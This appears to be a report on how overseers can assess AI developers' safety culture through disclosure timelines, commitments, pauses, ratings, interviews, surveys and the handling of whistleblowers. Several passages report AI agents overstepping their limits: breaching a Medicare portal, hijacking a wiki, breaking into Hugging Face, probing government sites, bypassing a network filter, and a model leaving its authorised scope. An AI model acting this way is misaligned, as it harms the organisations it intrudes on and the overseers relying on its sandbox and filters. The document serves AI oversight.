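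Kwon's explanation is plausible, since the security team found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs and had many other cases to sort out. An overseer could test it by comparing the email with what the team had written down by 12 August. The email was five paragraphs long, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that draws on the Guardian's reporting. If the team learned most of its contents after 12 August, fact-finding explains the delay. Otherwise, if the email added nothing to the August record, something else delayed it, and the drafts and the comments on them would probably show the cause.

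The order in which OpenAI notified the other organisations would also help an overseer judge the process. A company with many victims to notify would normally start with the most serious cases. If it started instead with those most likely to discover the intrusion themselves, an overseer would suspect that it was managing publicity.

In July, OpenAI had notified JFrog and Hugging Face much faster, each within about a day of establishing the facts. There are innocent reasons for the difference. The attack on Hugging Face was recent and involved credentials that someone might still have been using, whereas OpenAI found no sign that its agent still had access to Medicare's portal. Companies also have an established routine for reporting flaws in other people's software. Still, the July cases show that OpenAI could send a short warning without a full investigation.

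The Australian government is responsible for some of the later part of the nine-day delay, though OpenAI is responsible for choosing a public inbox. Services Australia opened the email about a day and a half after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and initially rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September.

Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, reports that Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September and did not mention the breach. An overseer would want to know whether Altman had heard about it by then. If he had not, news of a serious incident was not reaching the top of the company. If he had, the overseer would ask why he said nothing.

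OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials knew but decided not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has a point about the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU's Code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that agents taking over a wiki does not fit neatly into either category.

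The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's reporting deadlines are 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI treated the wiki as reportable before journalists found it. An overseer with access should ask for the record of the decision not to disclose, including any disagreement from safety staff.

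OpenAI's record only partly fits the pattern critics describe. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) and two others who criticise the company's treatment of its staff, argues that under voluntary self-policing developers share what they want and hide the rest. The wiki case fits this criticism well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI spoke after the victim, but only a day after discovering its own involvement. It also told Australia about the Medicare breach before anyone there had noticed, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have stayed undiscovered. The dates suggest a slow and disorganised company more than one with a policy of concealment, though they don't rule out that officials concealed particular cases.

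Outsiders can now judge OpenAI's disclosures against its own standard. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sorts cases into three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those needing minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have been classed as complex, so the new targets would not have helped.

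Kwon has separately promised that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Keeping that promise would close the gap. An overseer should track how many cases go to the slow track and how long they stay there, because that track is an obvious place to put an embarrassing case. At least three of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework dated from 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so the company had known about them for 114 days when it published them.

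### When a developer changes its promises

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

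The most obvious interpretation of the change is that competition has weakened the company's safety function. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons to continue, and the new condition removes the promise in those circumstances. But there is a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may be no safer, and a promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. The new policy also added published risk reports and a roadmap for safety work, which give outsiders more to check.

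Industry pressure, rather than a fault peculiar to Anthropic, could explain the change. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers think these changing commitments have undermined safety frameworks generally. If four companies facing the same competitors all back away from such promises, the change is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety function is worse than the others'. It is better evidence of how far an overseer should rely on voluntary promises from any of them.

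An overseer would learn more about Anthropic itself from the drafts. They would look for who first proposed the change, whether safety staff objected in writing, and what replies they got. Later in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, so the overseer should also ask what staff already knew about Mythos in February and whether the old promise might have applied to it. If the safety team had argued for the new policy months before anyone had test results, it would be hard to call the change a surrender.

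Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They point out that readers cannot tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. A regulator could require such a log with little effort. It should include rejected proposals, because a company whose safety staff keep asking for stricter rules and never get them has a problem that its published commitments would not show.

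### Pauses and a shelved model

When a developer gives up time or money on the advice of its safety function, that is usually better evidence than a promise. OpenAI gave up time or money several times in 2026. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face breach. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most capable models again. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

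These decisions show that OpenAI was able to stop, which nobody could have inferred from its written policies. They are weaker evidence of who made it stop. The July decision came four days after the public disclosure, and by late July the company faced journalists, politicians and the victim of an attack by its own agents. A firm with a powerless safety team might well have paused to protect its reputation.

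Even the reason for the September pause is uncertain. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent in training getting past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. If staff stopped the training because of what they had just seen, their safety function worked, but if the company stopped because the summer intrusions had become public, the pause mainly shows the effect of publicity.

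The decision on GPT-6.1 is the most encouraging because the reason came from OpenAI's own tests of a model that no customer had used. Outside pressure may still partly explain it. Another accident after that summer would have been unusually damaging, and OpenAI lost less by waiting because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. A similar decision in a quiet year, with a competitor about to overtake OpenAI, would be much stronger evidence.

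An overseer can partly separate these explanations by comparing the date of the first written recommendation to pause with the date of the first enquiry from a journalist or regulator. The overseer should also check who decided the pause could end, and whether they had set the conditions for ending it beforehand. A pause that ends on a planned date regardless of what staff have learned is closer to a publicity measure.

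An overseer should check computing logs as well as the order to stop, because a developer can announce a pause without fully carrying it out. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that every workload using the affected family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. This looks like an honest mistake, since that version had little traffic and the company disclosed it voluntarily.

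If a developer has never made a significant sacrifice for safety, the overseer should look at the cases that came closest, where safety staff asked for more time or a test result came near a threshold, and count how many were decided the way safety staff wanted.

### What public ratings can establish

People without access to a developer's files often rely on published ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's index. For its summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed.

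The index placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+, partly because of its broad range of tests. Evidence collection ended on 3 June. By then, OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team had seen some of this. Five weeks later, agents taking one of the company's safety tests broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known, since nothing about it was public. But the grade was partly based on the range of OpenAI's tests, and the danger came from how the company ran them and how staff responded to alerts.

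The index still recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before wide internal use, and that it end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's safeguards. It also concluded that several companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to their practice, which is a reason for caution about ratings like its own. Small differences between grades mean little, because each reviewer chose their own weights and the institute publishes only the average.

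Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks, which scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. The assessment covers risk culture, including whether a framework encourages staff to speak up, but a score for speaking up shows only that the company has written something about it. A developer could raise its score just by adding a paragraph, even if its engineers were afraid to object. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assess whether a commitment exists, not how good it is.

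Ratings are more informative when they cover conduct as well as written policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could compare the two only because the enforcement had become public. If a company punishes critics and nothing leaks, reviewers may not be able to distinguish it from one that listens to them.

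An overseer with access can use ratings mainly to choose what to trace. A low score for a missing promise is reliable, because anyone can read the framework and confirm that it is missing. If a promise earned a high score, it is worth checking against a real decision. At OpenAI, for example, an overseer could ask for every Safety Advisory Group recommendation from the past year and identify those the company's leaders did not follow.

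## Assessing safety culture by interview, survey and observation

A developer's files can show that a tester's memo went unanswered, but not how many memos testers decided not to write. To learn about those, an overseer has to talk to staff, survey them and watch them work. Supervisors in nuclear power and banking have done this for years, and an overseer of an AI developer could copy much of their method. Some evidence shows that the results predict safety, though the link is modest.

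### What people show, profess and assume

*Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook from the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, explains the psychologist Edgar Schein's three levels of organisational culture. The surface level is artefacts, the things a visitor can see or hear. The next level is the values that people profess. The deepest is basic assumptions, which people take for granted and often don't know they hold.

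At an AI developer, an artefact might be a launch form with a space for the safety team's signature. The professed value might be that the company will delay any launch its safety staff doubt. The assumption might be that a competitor will release a similar model within weeks anyway, so a delay would set the company back a great deal and protect nobody. An employee who holds that assumption can sincerely agree with the professed value and still never ask for a delay.

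A survey captures only the values staff profess, because they can't report assumptions they have never noticed. DNB uses employee surveys to measure values and norms of behaviour, and relies more on interviews to identify the underlying assumptions. Safety climate is what staff say about safety in a survey at one time, and it is only a partial measure of safety culture. A company could improve its safety climate with a good internal campaign without changing those assumptions.

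Schein defines culture as the assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and now teaches to new members as the correct way to think. An overseer can therefore try to uncover these assumptions by asking recent recruits what surprised them about how the company handles risk, and asking experienced staff what they would tell a new colleague who found a worrying result the night before a launch. If most of the experienced staff answer "Check with the launch manager before you write anything down", the overseer has learned something that a survey question about values would probably miss.

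Dixon-Woods and Martin, in *Organisational culture*, draw a different distinction, based on a very large study of England's National Health Service. Comfort-seeking managers look for reassurance, trust favourable data too much, and cannot or will not look for anything that might challenge it. Problem-sensing managers actively search for weaknesses, using several sources.

Senior managers at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that was the subject of a public inquiry, believed they were meeting quality standards while more than 900 staff reports about understaffing and other dangers went neglected. In East Kent, managers were reassured because most births ended without harm to mother or baby. An AI developer that cites thirty clean releases as proof of its safety makes much the same mistake.

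An overseer can test for this by asking senior managers what bad news they last went looking for and what they did about it. Dixon-Woods and Martin recommend techniques such as unannounced visits, shadowing staff and briefly swapping jobs. An AI executive could spend a night with the staff who respond to alerts. But visits achieve little if nobody acts on the findings, and staff who see them as an empty gesture may learn to keep quiet. Dixon-Woods and Martin also warn that organisations preoccupied with proving compliance to outsiders can develop serious blind spots. An overseer who demands too many reports could therefore make a developer more comfort-seeking.

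### How the US nuclear regulator judges culture

In June 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement on the safety culture it expects at nuclear plants. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reviewed the research for the NRC, covering traits such as leadership, personal accountability, continuous learning and a respectful work environment. The NRC also looks for a "safety conscious work environment", which *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* defines as one where employees are encouraged to take concerns to their managers and to the NRC without fear of retaliation.

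The policy statement is an expectation, not a requirement, which Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, regards as a serious weakness. The NRC can still act on culture indirectly, through faults that its inspectors find. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe how this worked around 2011:

1. An inspector found a fault, such as a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order.
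2. The inspector considered what had contributed most to it. If the cause seemed to go beyond one worker, such as poor control of work across the plant, the inspector tagged the finding with that cause.
3. At two points in the yearly cycle, NRC staff reviewed the tags. Four or more findings with the same tag within twelve months counted as a theme.
4. If NRC staff were also dissatisfied with what the plant was doing about the theme, they recorded a "substantive cross-cutting issue".
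5. Each quarter, the NRC also placed every plant in one of five categories according to its inspection findings and performance figures. The worst could lead to an order to shut down.

This method starts with faults that an inspector can prove and draws conclusions about culture only when those faults form a pattern. A plant's managers can explain away one missing work order more easily than four with the same cause.

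This method is less likely to show inspectors what people are afraid to say. No plant had a substantive issue concerning the freedom to raise concerns at the end of 2010 or 2011. Yet during 2010 the NRC received an average of about six allegations per site from plant staff and contractors, and 66 from one site. Allegations cover everything from maintenance to harassment, so these numbers don't prove that anyone was afraid, but 66 from one site in a year is a good reason to go there and ask staff whether they are.

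Regulators can have the same problem. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) credits the NRC with repeatedly restoring a healthy safety culture at plants, but also cites surveys in which an unacceptably high share of the NRC's own staff feared reprisal. An overseer that surveys a developer's employees should ask its own staff the same questions.

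An overseer of an AI developer could also use tags. In the invented release described earlier, the final model arrived late, the committee received a memo two days after launch, and someone softened a sentence about crashed tests. If four faults like these in a year had the same cause, such as too little testing time, the overseer would have evidence about the company's culture that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

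The overseer could then ask the company to assess its own culture, and have an outside team repeat part of the assessment without seeing the company's results. If the company rates itself much more favourably than the outsiders do, it is probably comfort-seeking. A return visit six months later would show whether the company had changed anything.

Focus groups can help explain a difference between the two assessments. Six or eight people of similar rank, with no manager present, will often correct one another about how things really work. But everyone in the room learns who said what, so a focus group is a bad place to ask about retaliation. The overseer should use focus groups to learn about habits that everyone knows, and save questions whose answers could get someone into trouble for private interviews.

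### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

The Dutch central bank (DNB) began to supervise behaviour and culture after the 2008 financial crisis. It had concluded that banks' governance structures were often adequate, but that boards had behaved badly within them. By 2015 it had completed just over fifty assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices.

DNB's supervisors start by reading about the institution's business, its governance and its past staff surveys. They choose a central question, such as which of two boards is really in charge, and one important decision to study in detail, such as a merger. Then they meet the managers in person to explain their plans. DNB thinks a meeting builds more trust than a letter, and that people seldom reveal what is really going on until they trust the supervisor.

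Next, the supervisors collect evidence about the chosen decision. They read the minutes and ask each board member to complete a self-assessment. Some members have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they did not understand the questions. The supervisors also interview board members and some staff, and may survey employees at all levels.

Two supervisors sit in on a board meeting, usually towards the end of the assessment. They pay more attention to who speaks, how often, and whom the chairman ignores than to the subject under discussion. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered while the chairman spoke, and another member stared at the ceiling. The board members admitted afterwards that they distrusted one another.

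DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* lists other signs to look for in meetings and minutes. One bad sign is that a board always consults its members in the same order, because the last to speak may have little left to add. Another is that the minutes are too brief to show what the board considered before deciding.

Each interviewer first sorts the evidence alone, and then the team compares notes. The team accepts a conclusion only if several methods support it. Supervisors who took no part in the inspection challenge the findings, and do so again after the team gives its final rating of red, orange or green. This is sensible because two people can easily interpret the same silence in a meeting differently.

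More than half of the boards that DNB assessed had serious cultural problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. DNB selects institutions by risk, so the proportion is probably lower across the whole sector.

Bankers disagree about how much DNB, the Dutch central bank, sees when it observes board meetings. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, bankers and their advisers. One banker recalled that board members forgot about the observers after five minutes. Another said his board settled its disagreements before the observed meeting so that DNB would not misinterpret them, and an adviser said his clients preferred to postpone sensitive topics.

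An AI developer's release committee could also put off difficult releases until an observer has left. To check for this, the overseer could compare the minutes of observed meetings with those of the meetings just before and after. If difficult releases regularly come up the week after the observer has left, the committee is hiding its disagreements. An embedded evaluator who attends every week for months will be harder to avoid.

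Some bankers also told Conley and colleagues that DNB focuses too much on the top of an institution, and one called middle managers the most important agents of change. *De Nederlandsche Bank*, from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, likewise notes that DNB spends less time on how culture develops from below. This focus matters even more at an AI developer, where the people who decide whether to repeat a test may be several levels below the board.

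Nobody has clearly shown that DNB's method makes banks safer. An independent consultancy reported mostly favourable reactions, but many came from board members whom DNB supervises. Conley and colleagues conclude that the tangible effect is still unproven. DNB's later review, *From reflex to reflection*, concludes that matters have improved at banks. That may be right, but banks have faced many other new rules since the crisis, and DNB is judging the results of its own work.

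### Interviewing staff at an AI developer

Interviews are the core of DNB's method. The chipmaker Nvidia's AI safety framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, also describes interviews with engineering teams as a way to uncover early warning signs and internal safety practices.

Staff at AI developers will talk to outsiders under the right conditions. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers spoke to current and former research scientists from leading AI companies, among others, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Before asking any questions, they explained how they would protect anonymity, and the paper identified each person only by job and type of employer. Part of the interview covered how companies make deployment decisions. But general opinions about automation are much safer to share than a complaint about one's own manager, so an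 overseer should expect staff to be more cautious.

The overseer should choose interviewees at random from a complete staff list, with separate draws for the safety team, the builders, the product teams and the staff who respond to alerts. It should also interview every executive who can approve a release, and people who left in the past two years, because they no longer depend on the company for promotion. Some former staff will be bitter and others will still own shares, so their accounts need as much checking as anyone else's.

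Interviewing junior staff first helps the overseer ask managers about specific problems. Nobody else from the company should be in the room. One interviewer can ask the questions while another takes notes, because recording, though more accurate, may frighten people. The interviewers in the 2025 research recorded their conversations on Google's video service, which would be unsuitable for an investigation of Google.

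DNB asks people to describe a particular event, because a general question invites the official answer. The same approach works for safety decisions:

| Question | What to listen for | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last disagree with a decision about risk, and what happened? | A date, names and an outcome | The file on that decision |
| Who could stop the next release alone? | Whether everyone gives the same name | The company's safety framework |
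| What did you recently decide was not worth raising? | Subjects that several people avoid | Survey answers and other interviews |
| What would you tell a new colleague who found a problem the night before launch? | How people really report problems | The official procedure and recent recruits' accounts |
| Did anyone help you prepare for this interview? | Briefings or suggested answers | A copy of the briefing |

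The question about the last disagreement is probably the most useful. In the invented release, the tester could describe asking on the morning of 17 March for three more days and getting no reply. The overseer can check nearly all of that account against the file. If nobody on a safety team can remember a disagreement in the past year, something is probably wrong, because people who assess dangerous models against a deadline ought to disagree sometimes.

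The overseer should then compare managers' answers with those of their staff. Suppose the launch manager says that testers always get the time they need, while four testers each describe a request that nobody answered. The manager may be lying or may never have received the requests. Either way, the company's leaders misunderstand how their own process works, as Boeing's did.

Identical phrases from several interviewees can be a sign of coaching, though some repetition is harmless because colleagues share jargon. If seven of twelve people say the company has "a robust culture of constructive challenge", the overseer should ask each of them for the latest example. People who believe the phrase will usually have one. During one inspection, DNB's supervisors noticed that the word "respect" came up often, and asked every board member what it meant. They concluded that the members were still being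 polite to one another, which prevented plain criticism.

The overseer also has to protect the people it interviews. It should speak to enough people, including some who are unlikely to know anything, that the company can't work out who reported a problem. It should also avoid repeating one person's story to another in a recognisable form. Even when the overseer can't publish what someone said, it can use it to decide which documents to request.

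### How many interviews are enough

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a developer's staff saw a manager override a safety sign-off. Each randomly chosen interviewee has a 95% chance of not having seen it, so the probability that none of n interviewees saw it is 0.95^n. This probability is 36% for twenty interviewees and 5% for sixty.

This assumes that everyone who saw the override would mention it. If only half would, each interview has a 2.5% chance of revealing it, and sixty interviews would miss it 22% of the time (0.975^60 ≈ 0.22). The overseer would need about 120 interviews to bring that down to 5%. Halving the share of witnesses who would speak up doubles the number of interviews needed, which is a good reason to spend time protecting interviewees.

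Conducting 120 interviews is feasible. If each takes five hours of staff time, including notes and checking, the total is 600 hours, which a team of six could complete in two and a half weeks.

The overseer can often do fewer interviews by choosing the right team. Suppose the company has 400 employees, and the 20 who saw the override all belong to a safety team of 40. If only half of those witnesses would talk, each interview with that team has a one in four chance of revealing the override, and twelve interviews would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.75^12 ≈ 0.03). The overseer still needs some interviews elsewhere, because interviewing only the safety team would miss an override that only the product team saw.

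More interviews also produce more false reports. If 2% of staff would wrongly claim to have seen an override, perhaps because they misunderstood a meeting, sixty interviews have a 70% chance of producing at least one such claim. A single report is a reason to look for the record of the decision, but it doesn't establish that an override happened.

This arithmetic does not hold if the company picks the interviewees. Suppose it offers a list on which only 1% of people saw the override, and half of those would mention it. Sixty interviews would then have a 74% chance of missing it, compared with 22% for a random sample. If the company knows who saw it and leaves them all out, no number of interviews from its list will reveal it.

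Even if the company does not intend to hide anything, a manager asked to suggest interviewees will naturally think of people who are articulate, senior and fairly happy in their jobs. These people are less likely than most to have had their warnings ignored.

An overseer that can't choose all the interviewees should try to choose half of them and compare their answers with those of the people the company chose. Suppose one of the 30 people chosen by the company reports undue pressure, and nine of the 30 chosen by the overseer do. If the two groups had the same experiences, a difference at least that large in that direction would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time. The overseer would then have strong evidence that the company's selection was misleading, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

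If the company insists on choosing all the interviewees, the overseer can still ask each one who else it should talk to, and can find former employees without the company's help. The overseer's report should also state who chose the interviewees, because a finding that none of them reported undue pressure means very little if the company chose them all.

### What a survey can add

A survey can reach many more people than interviews can and show how common a problem is, but its value depends heavily on the questions. Morrow and colleagues asked nuclear plant staff to rate their agreement with sixty statements on a scale from one to seven. The lowest average was 5.07, for managers' commitment to safety, and the highest was 6.54, for personal responsibility, which included "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Almost everyone agreed with the personal responsibility statements,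 so they did little to distinguish good plants from bad ones, and their scores had little connection with most measures of performance.

Questions about events are more useful than questions about values. For example, an overseer could ask, "In the past six months, have you seen someone sign a risk assessment that they disagreed with?" The overseer should use the same wording each year, because otherwise a change in the answers might be due to the new wording rather than a change in the company.

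People who don't reply to a survey can matter as much to its findings as those who do. In the nuclear survey, 48% of those invited responded. Suppose the same proportion of an AI developer's staff responded, and 10% of respondents reported undue pressure. The true figure for all staff would be about 5% if nobody else had experienced it, and about 57% if everyone else had. Neither extreme is likely, but frightened people have a reason not to respond. The overseer can interview a random sample of those who didn't reply, if it can contact them without the company learning who they are.

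An average for the whole company can also hide a bad team. Morrow and colleagues' published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between plants, and the rest came from differences among people at the same plant. A reliable plant average therefore needs many respondents. With about 46 respondents per plant, roughly 73% of the variation between plant averages reflected real differences, but with ten it would have been about 37%.

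AI developers' safety teams may be small, and if the overseer reports results for a team of eight, the manager may be able to guess who complained. One solution is randomised response. Each person is asked whether they have experienced a particular problem and privately tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't show whether that person has experienced the problem, but the overseer can still estimate how many people have. If 60% answer "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the people who got heads. The other ten come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have experienced the problem.

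The method is less precise than a direct question. With 200 respondents, the margin of error on that 20% is about 14 percentage points either way, rather than about six. The method is worth using for questions that staff would otherwise be afraid to answer, but it won't make a survey of eight people reliable.

### How well culture measures predict safety

Morrow and colleagues tested whether scores on this kind of survey are related to a plant's performance. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly selected people at each of 63 sites, 97% of the US industry, to take it. They used 2,876 responses and compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

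A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. Here a negative correlation means that plants with better survey scores had fewer problems:

| Problem | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations by staff to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
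| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Errors by staff | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Six of the eleven measures had a statistically significant correlation with the overall score in 2010, and seven did in 2011. If the scores were unrelated to performance, about one of the 22 results would be significant by chance. The relationship is therefore probably real, although two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the industry's own institute, and both organisations have an interest in safety culture.

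The correlation is too weak to judge a single plant. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so survey scores shared only about 7% of the variation in the next year's unplanned shutdowns. If both measures followed a bell curve, a plant with a below-average score would have a 59% chance of more shutdowns than average the next year, compared with 50% if scores and shutdowns were unrelated. That might help a regulator decide which plants to inspect first, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

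Results for individual topics are even less reliable. In 2010 the quality of training had the strongest correlation with unplanned shutdowns, at −0.46, but a year later that correlation was −0.09. With nine topics, eleven measures and two years, about ten of the 198 correlations would be significant by chance alone. An overseer should therefore be wary of claims that a single survey question predicts accidents.

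Studies in other industries have found links of similar strength. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Better safety scores went with fewer accidents and injuries (correlations between −0.22 and −0.39). They correlated more strongly with staff's own reports of safe behaviour (0.43 to 0.61). Part of that stronger correlation may arise because the same people often answered both sets of questions, and someone who is happy at work may answer both positively.

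It is much harder to show that a good culture causes good performance. Staff may rate their plant badly because it has just had an emergency shutdown. The 2010 survey ran from June to August, so some of that year's problems had already happened. The 2011 results are better evidence because the survey came first, but a badly maintained plant could have problems and unhappy staff in both years.

Studies that follow workplaces over time have had mixed results. One study of offshore oil and gas found correlations in the expected direction, but with only thirteen installations they were not statistically significant. Another followed work groups for five years and found that a better safety climate led to more motivation and safer behaviour, and that safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents in the following year. The climate score did not directly predict those accidents. A third, in one manufacturing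 company, found that safety climate predicted minor injuries over five months.

An AI overseer should be even more cautious about using a survey score to predict a disaster. These studies mostly measured shutdowns, injuries and everyday behaviour, because severe accidents were too rare to count. A developer could do well on all the equivalent measures and still misjudge a dangerous new ability in its next model.

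There are also too few large AI developers to repeat the nuclear study. With nine companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the size of most correlations found in the nuclear industry. An overseer can learn more by comparing teams within one company and repeating the survey every year. If the safety team's score falls while the product team's rises, the overseer should interview both teams to find out what changed.

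## Handling staff warnings, resignations and dismissals

Some employees contact an overseer before anyone interviews them, and others speak up only after leaving the company. How the overseer handles the first few warnings largely determines whether it receives more, because other staff will watch what happens to the people who spoke.

### When a warning arrives

In the invented release described earlier, suppose the tester writes to an outside evaluator a week after the launch: "The head of safety is fixing scores to please the launch manager." The evaluator could handle the message in five steps:

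1. Protect the source. The evaluator shares the tester's name only with colleagues who need it, and asks which details would give the tester away.
2. Separate what the tester saw from what they inferred. The tester saw that five solved tasks had disappeared from the score, and heard the launch manager complain about it. That the complaint caused the removal is an inference.
3. Find a second route to the same fact. The version history of the task list shows who removed the tasks and when, whether or not anyone believes the tester.
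4. Act without revealing who spoke. Instead of asking for that one file, the evaluator asks for the version histories of every test in the last four releases.
5. Report back. The evaluator tells the tester within a month what it will check, and later what it found.

The broad request protects the tester only if the evaluator makes similar requests when nobody has complained. Otherwise the company will learn that a request for version histories means somebody has complained.

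Acting quickly on a warning can also conflict with protecting the person who gave it. In the invented example, the model was over its threshold and already on sale, so the evaluator might have to ask for extra safeguards the same day, even though such a quick request would make managers wonder who had spoken. The evaluator should warn the tester about this and should not promise complete secrecy, since a court could order it to reveal the tester's name. It should also hear from the head of safety before reaching a conclusion about her, because the tester may have misunderstood what she did.

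The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a well-developed version of this process. A worker doesn't need proof to start an inquiry, because the NRC treats even an unverified claim of wrongdoing or inadequacy in work it regulates as an allegation. NRC staff write back with a list of the concerns as they understood them, so the worker can correct mistakes early. A panel of managers then decides, for each concern, whether to send inspectors, open an investigation or ask the plant's owner for an explanation.

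Asking the owner is quick but can easily expose the worker who raised the concern. The NRC first considers whether the request would identify the worker and whether the worker has accused the people who would answer it. It also evaluates the owner's answer before accepting it. When the inquiry ends, NRC staff write to the worker again to explain what they found. If the worker alleges retaliation, the NRC can penalise the company, and the Department of Labor can order it to reinstate the worker.

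The NRC can also act when a whole group of staff is afraid to raise concerns, without proving that anyone punished a particular person. In March 2016 it sent a "chilled work environment" letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the Watts Bar nuclear plant. The NRC had concluded that staff in the operations department, who run the reactors, did not feel free to raise safety concerns through all the available channels. It asked the Authority to explain how it would fix the problem.

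Because the letter concerned a department, the NRC did not have to expose any one operator or settle an individual dispute. It also published the letter, so other staff could see that the regulator had listened. A company can respond to such a letter with little more than a training course, so the regulator has to ask the same staff later whether anything has changed.

An AI overseer could write a similar letter about, say, the sixty people who test a developer's models, but a letter about a team of four would nearly identify the source.

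### Why formal channels lose concerns

Even a good process handles only the concerns that staff are willing to submit. In *Making soft intelligence hard*, Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018) examined why staff at three large teaching hospitals in two countries keep some concerns to themselves. One hospital had commissioned the research after a serious problem harmed patients. The researchers interviewed 57 leaders or senior managers and 108 frontline staff, from doctors to housekeepers, by telephone.

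The hospitals had many ways to report a problem, including online forms, surveys and meetings to review deaths and complications. Their leaders said they wanted to hear about everything, but they tended to turn the worries people brought them into formal cases. One medical director said that a worried receptionist would usually be told to fill out an incident report. Managers then collected each side's version, partly to be fair and partly to protect the hospital against lawsuits and complaints of bullying.

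This worked well enough for a wrong dose or faulty equipment, but staff were much less willing to report a colleague's behaviour or competence. They thought they would have to prove what was only a suspicion, and they feared damaging working relationships or getting someone dismissed over a misunderstanding. Two trainee doctors who had each noticed that a senior doctor smelled of alcohol spent about three days discussing what to do before they told their programme director.

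Martin and colleagues conclude that a reporting channel that requires certainty can miss the vague early worries that would be most useful for preventing harm. They doubt that easier forms or more encouragement would fully solve this. Some managers seemed to do better by listening without automatically starting an inquiry. One doctor said informal coffee meetings with nurses made it easier to have a difficult conversation later. The researchers still regard formal systems as vital, and want informal ones to work alongside them.

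The study can't show how many concerns the hospitals lost or whether coffee meetings brought in more, because it relied on interviews alone. Department heads forwarded the invitations and only volunteers took part, so the most frightened staff may have stayed away.

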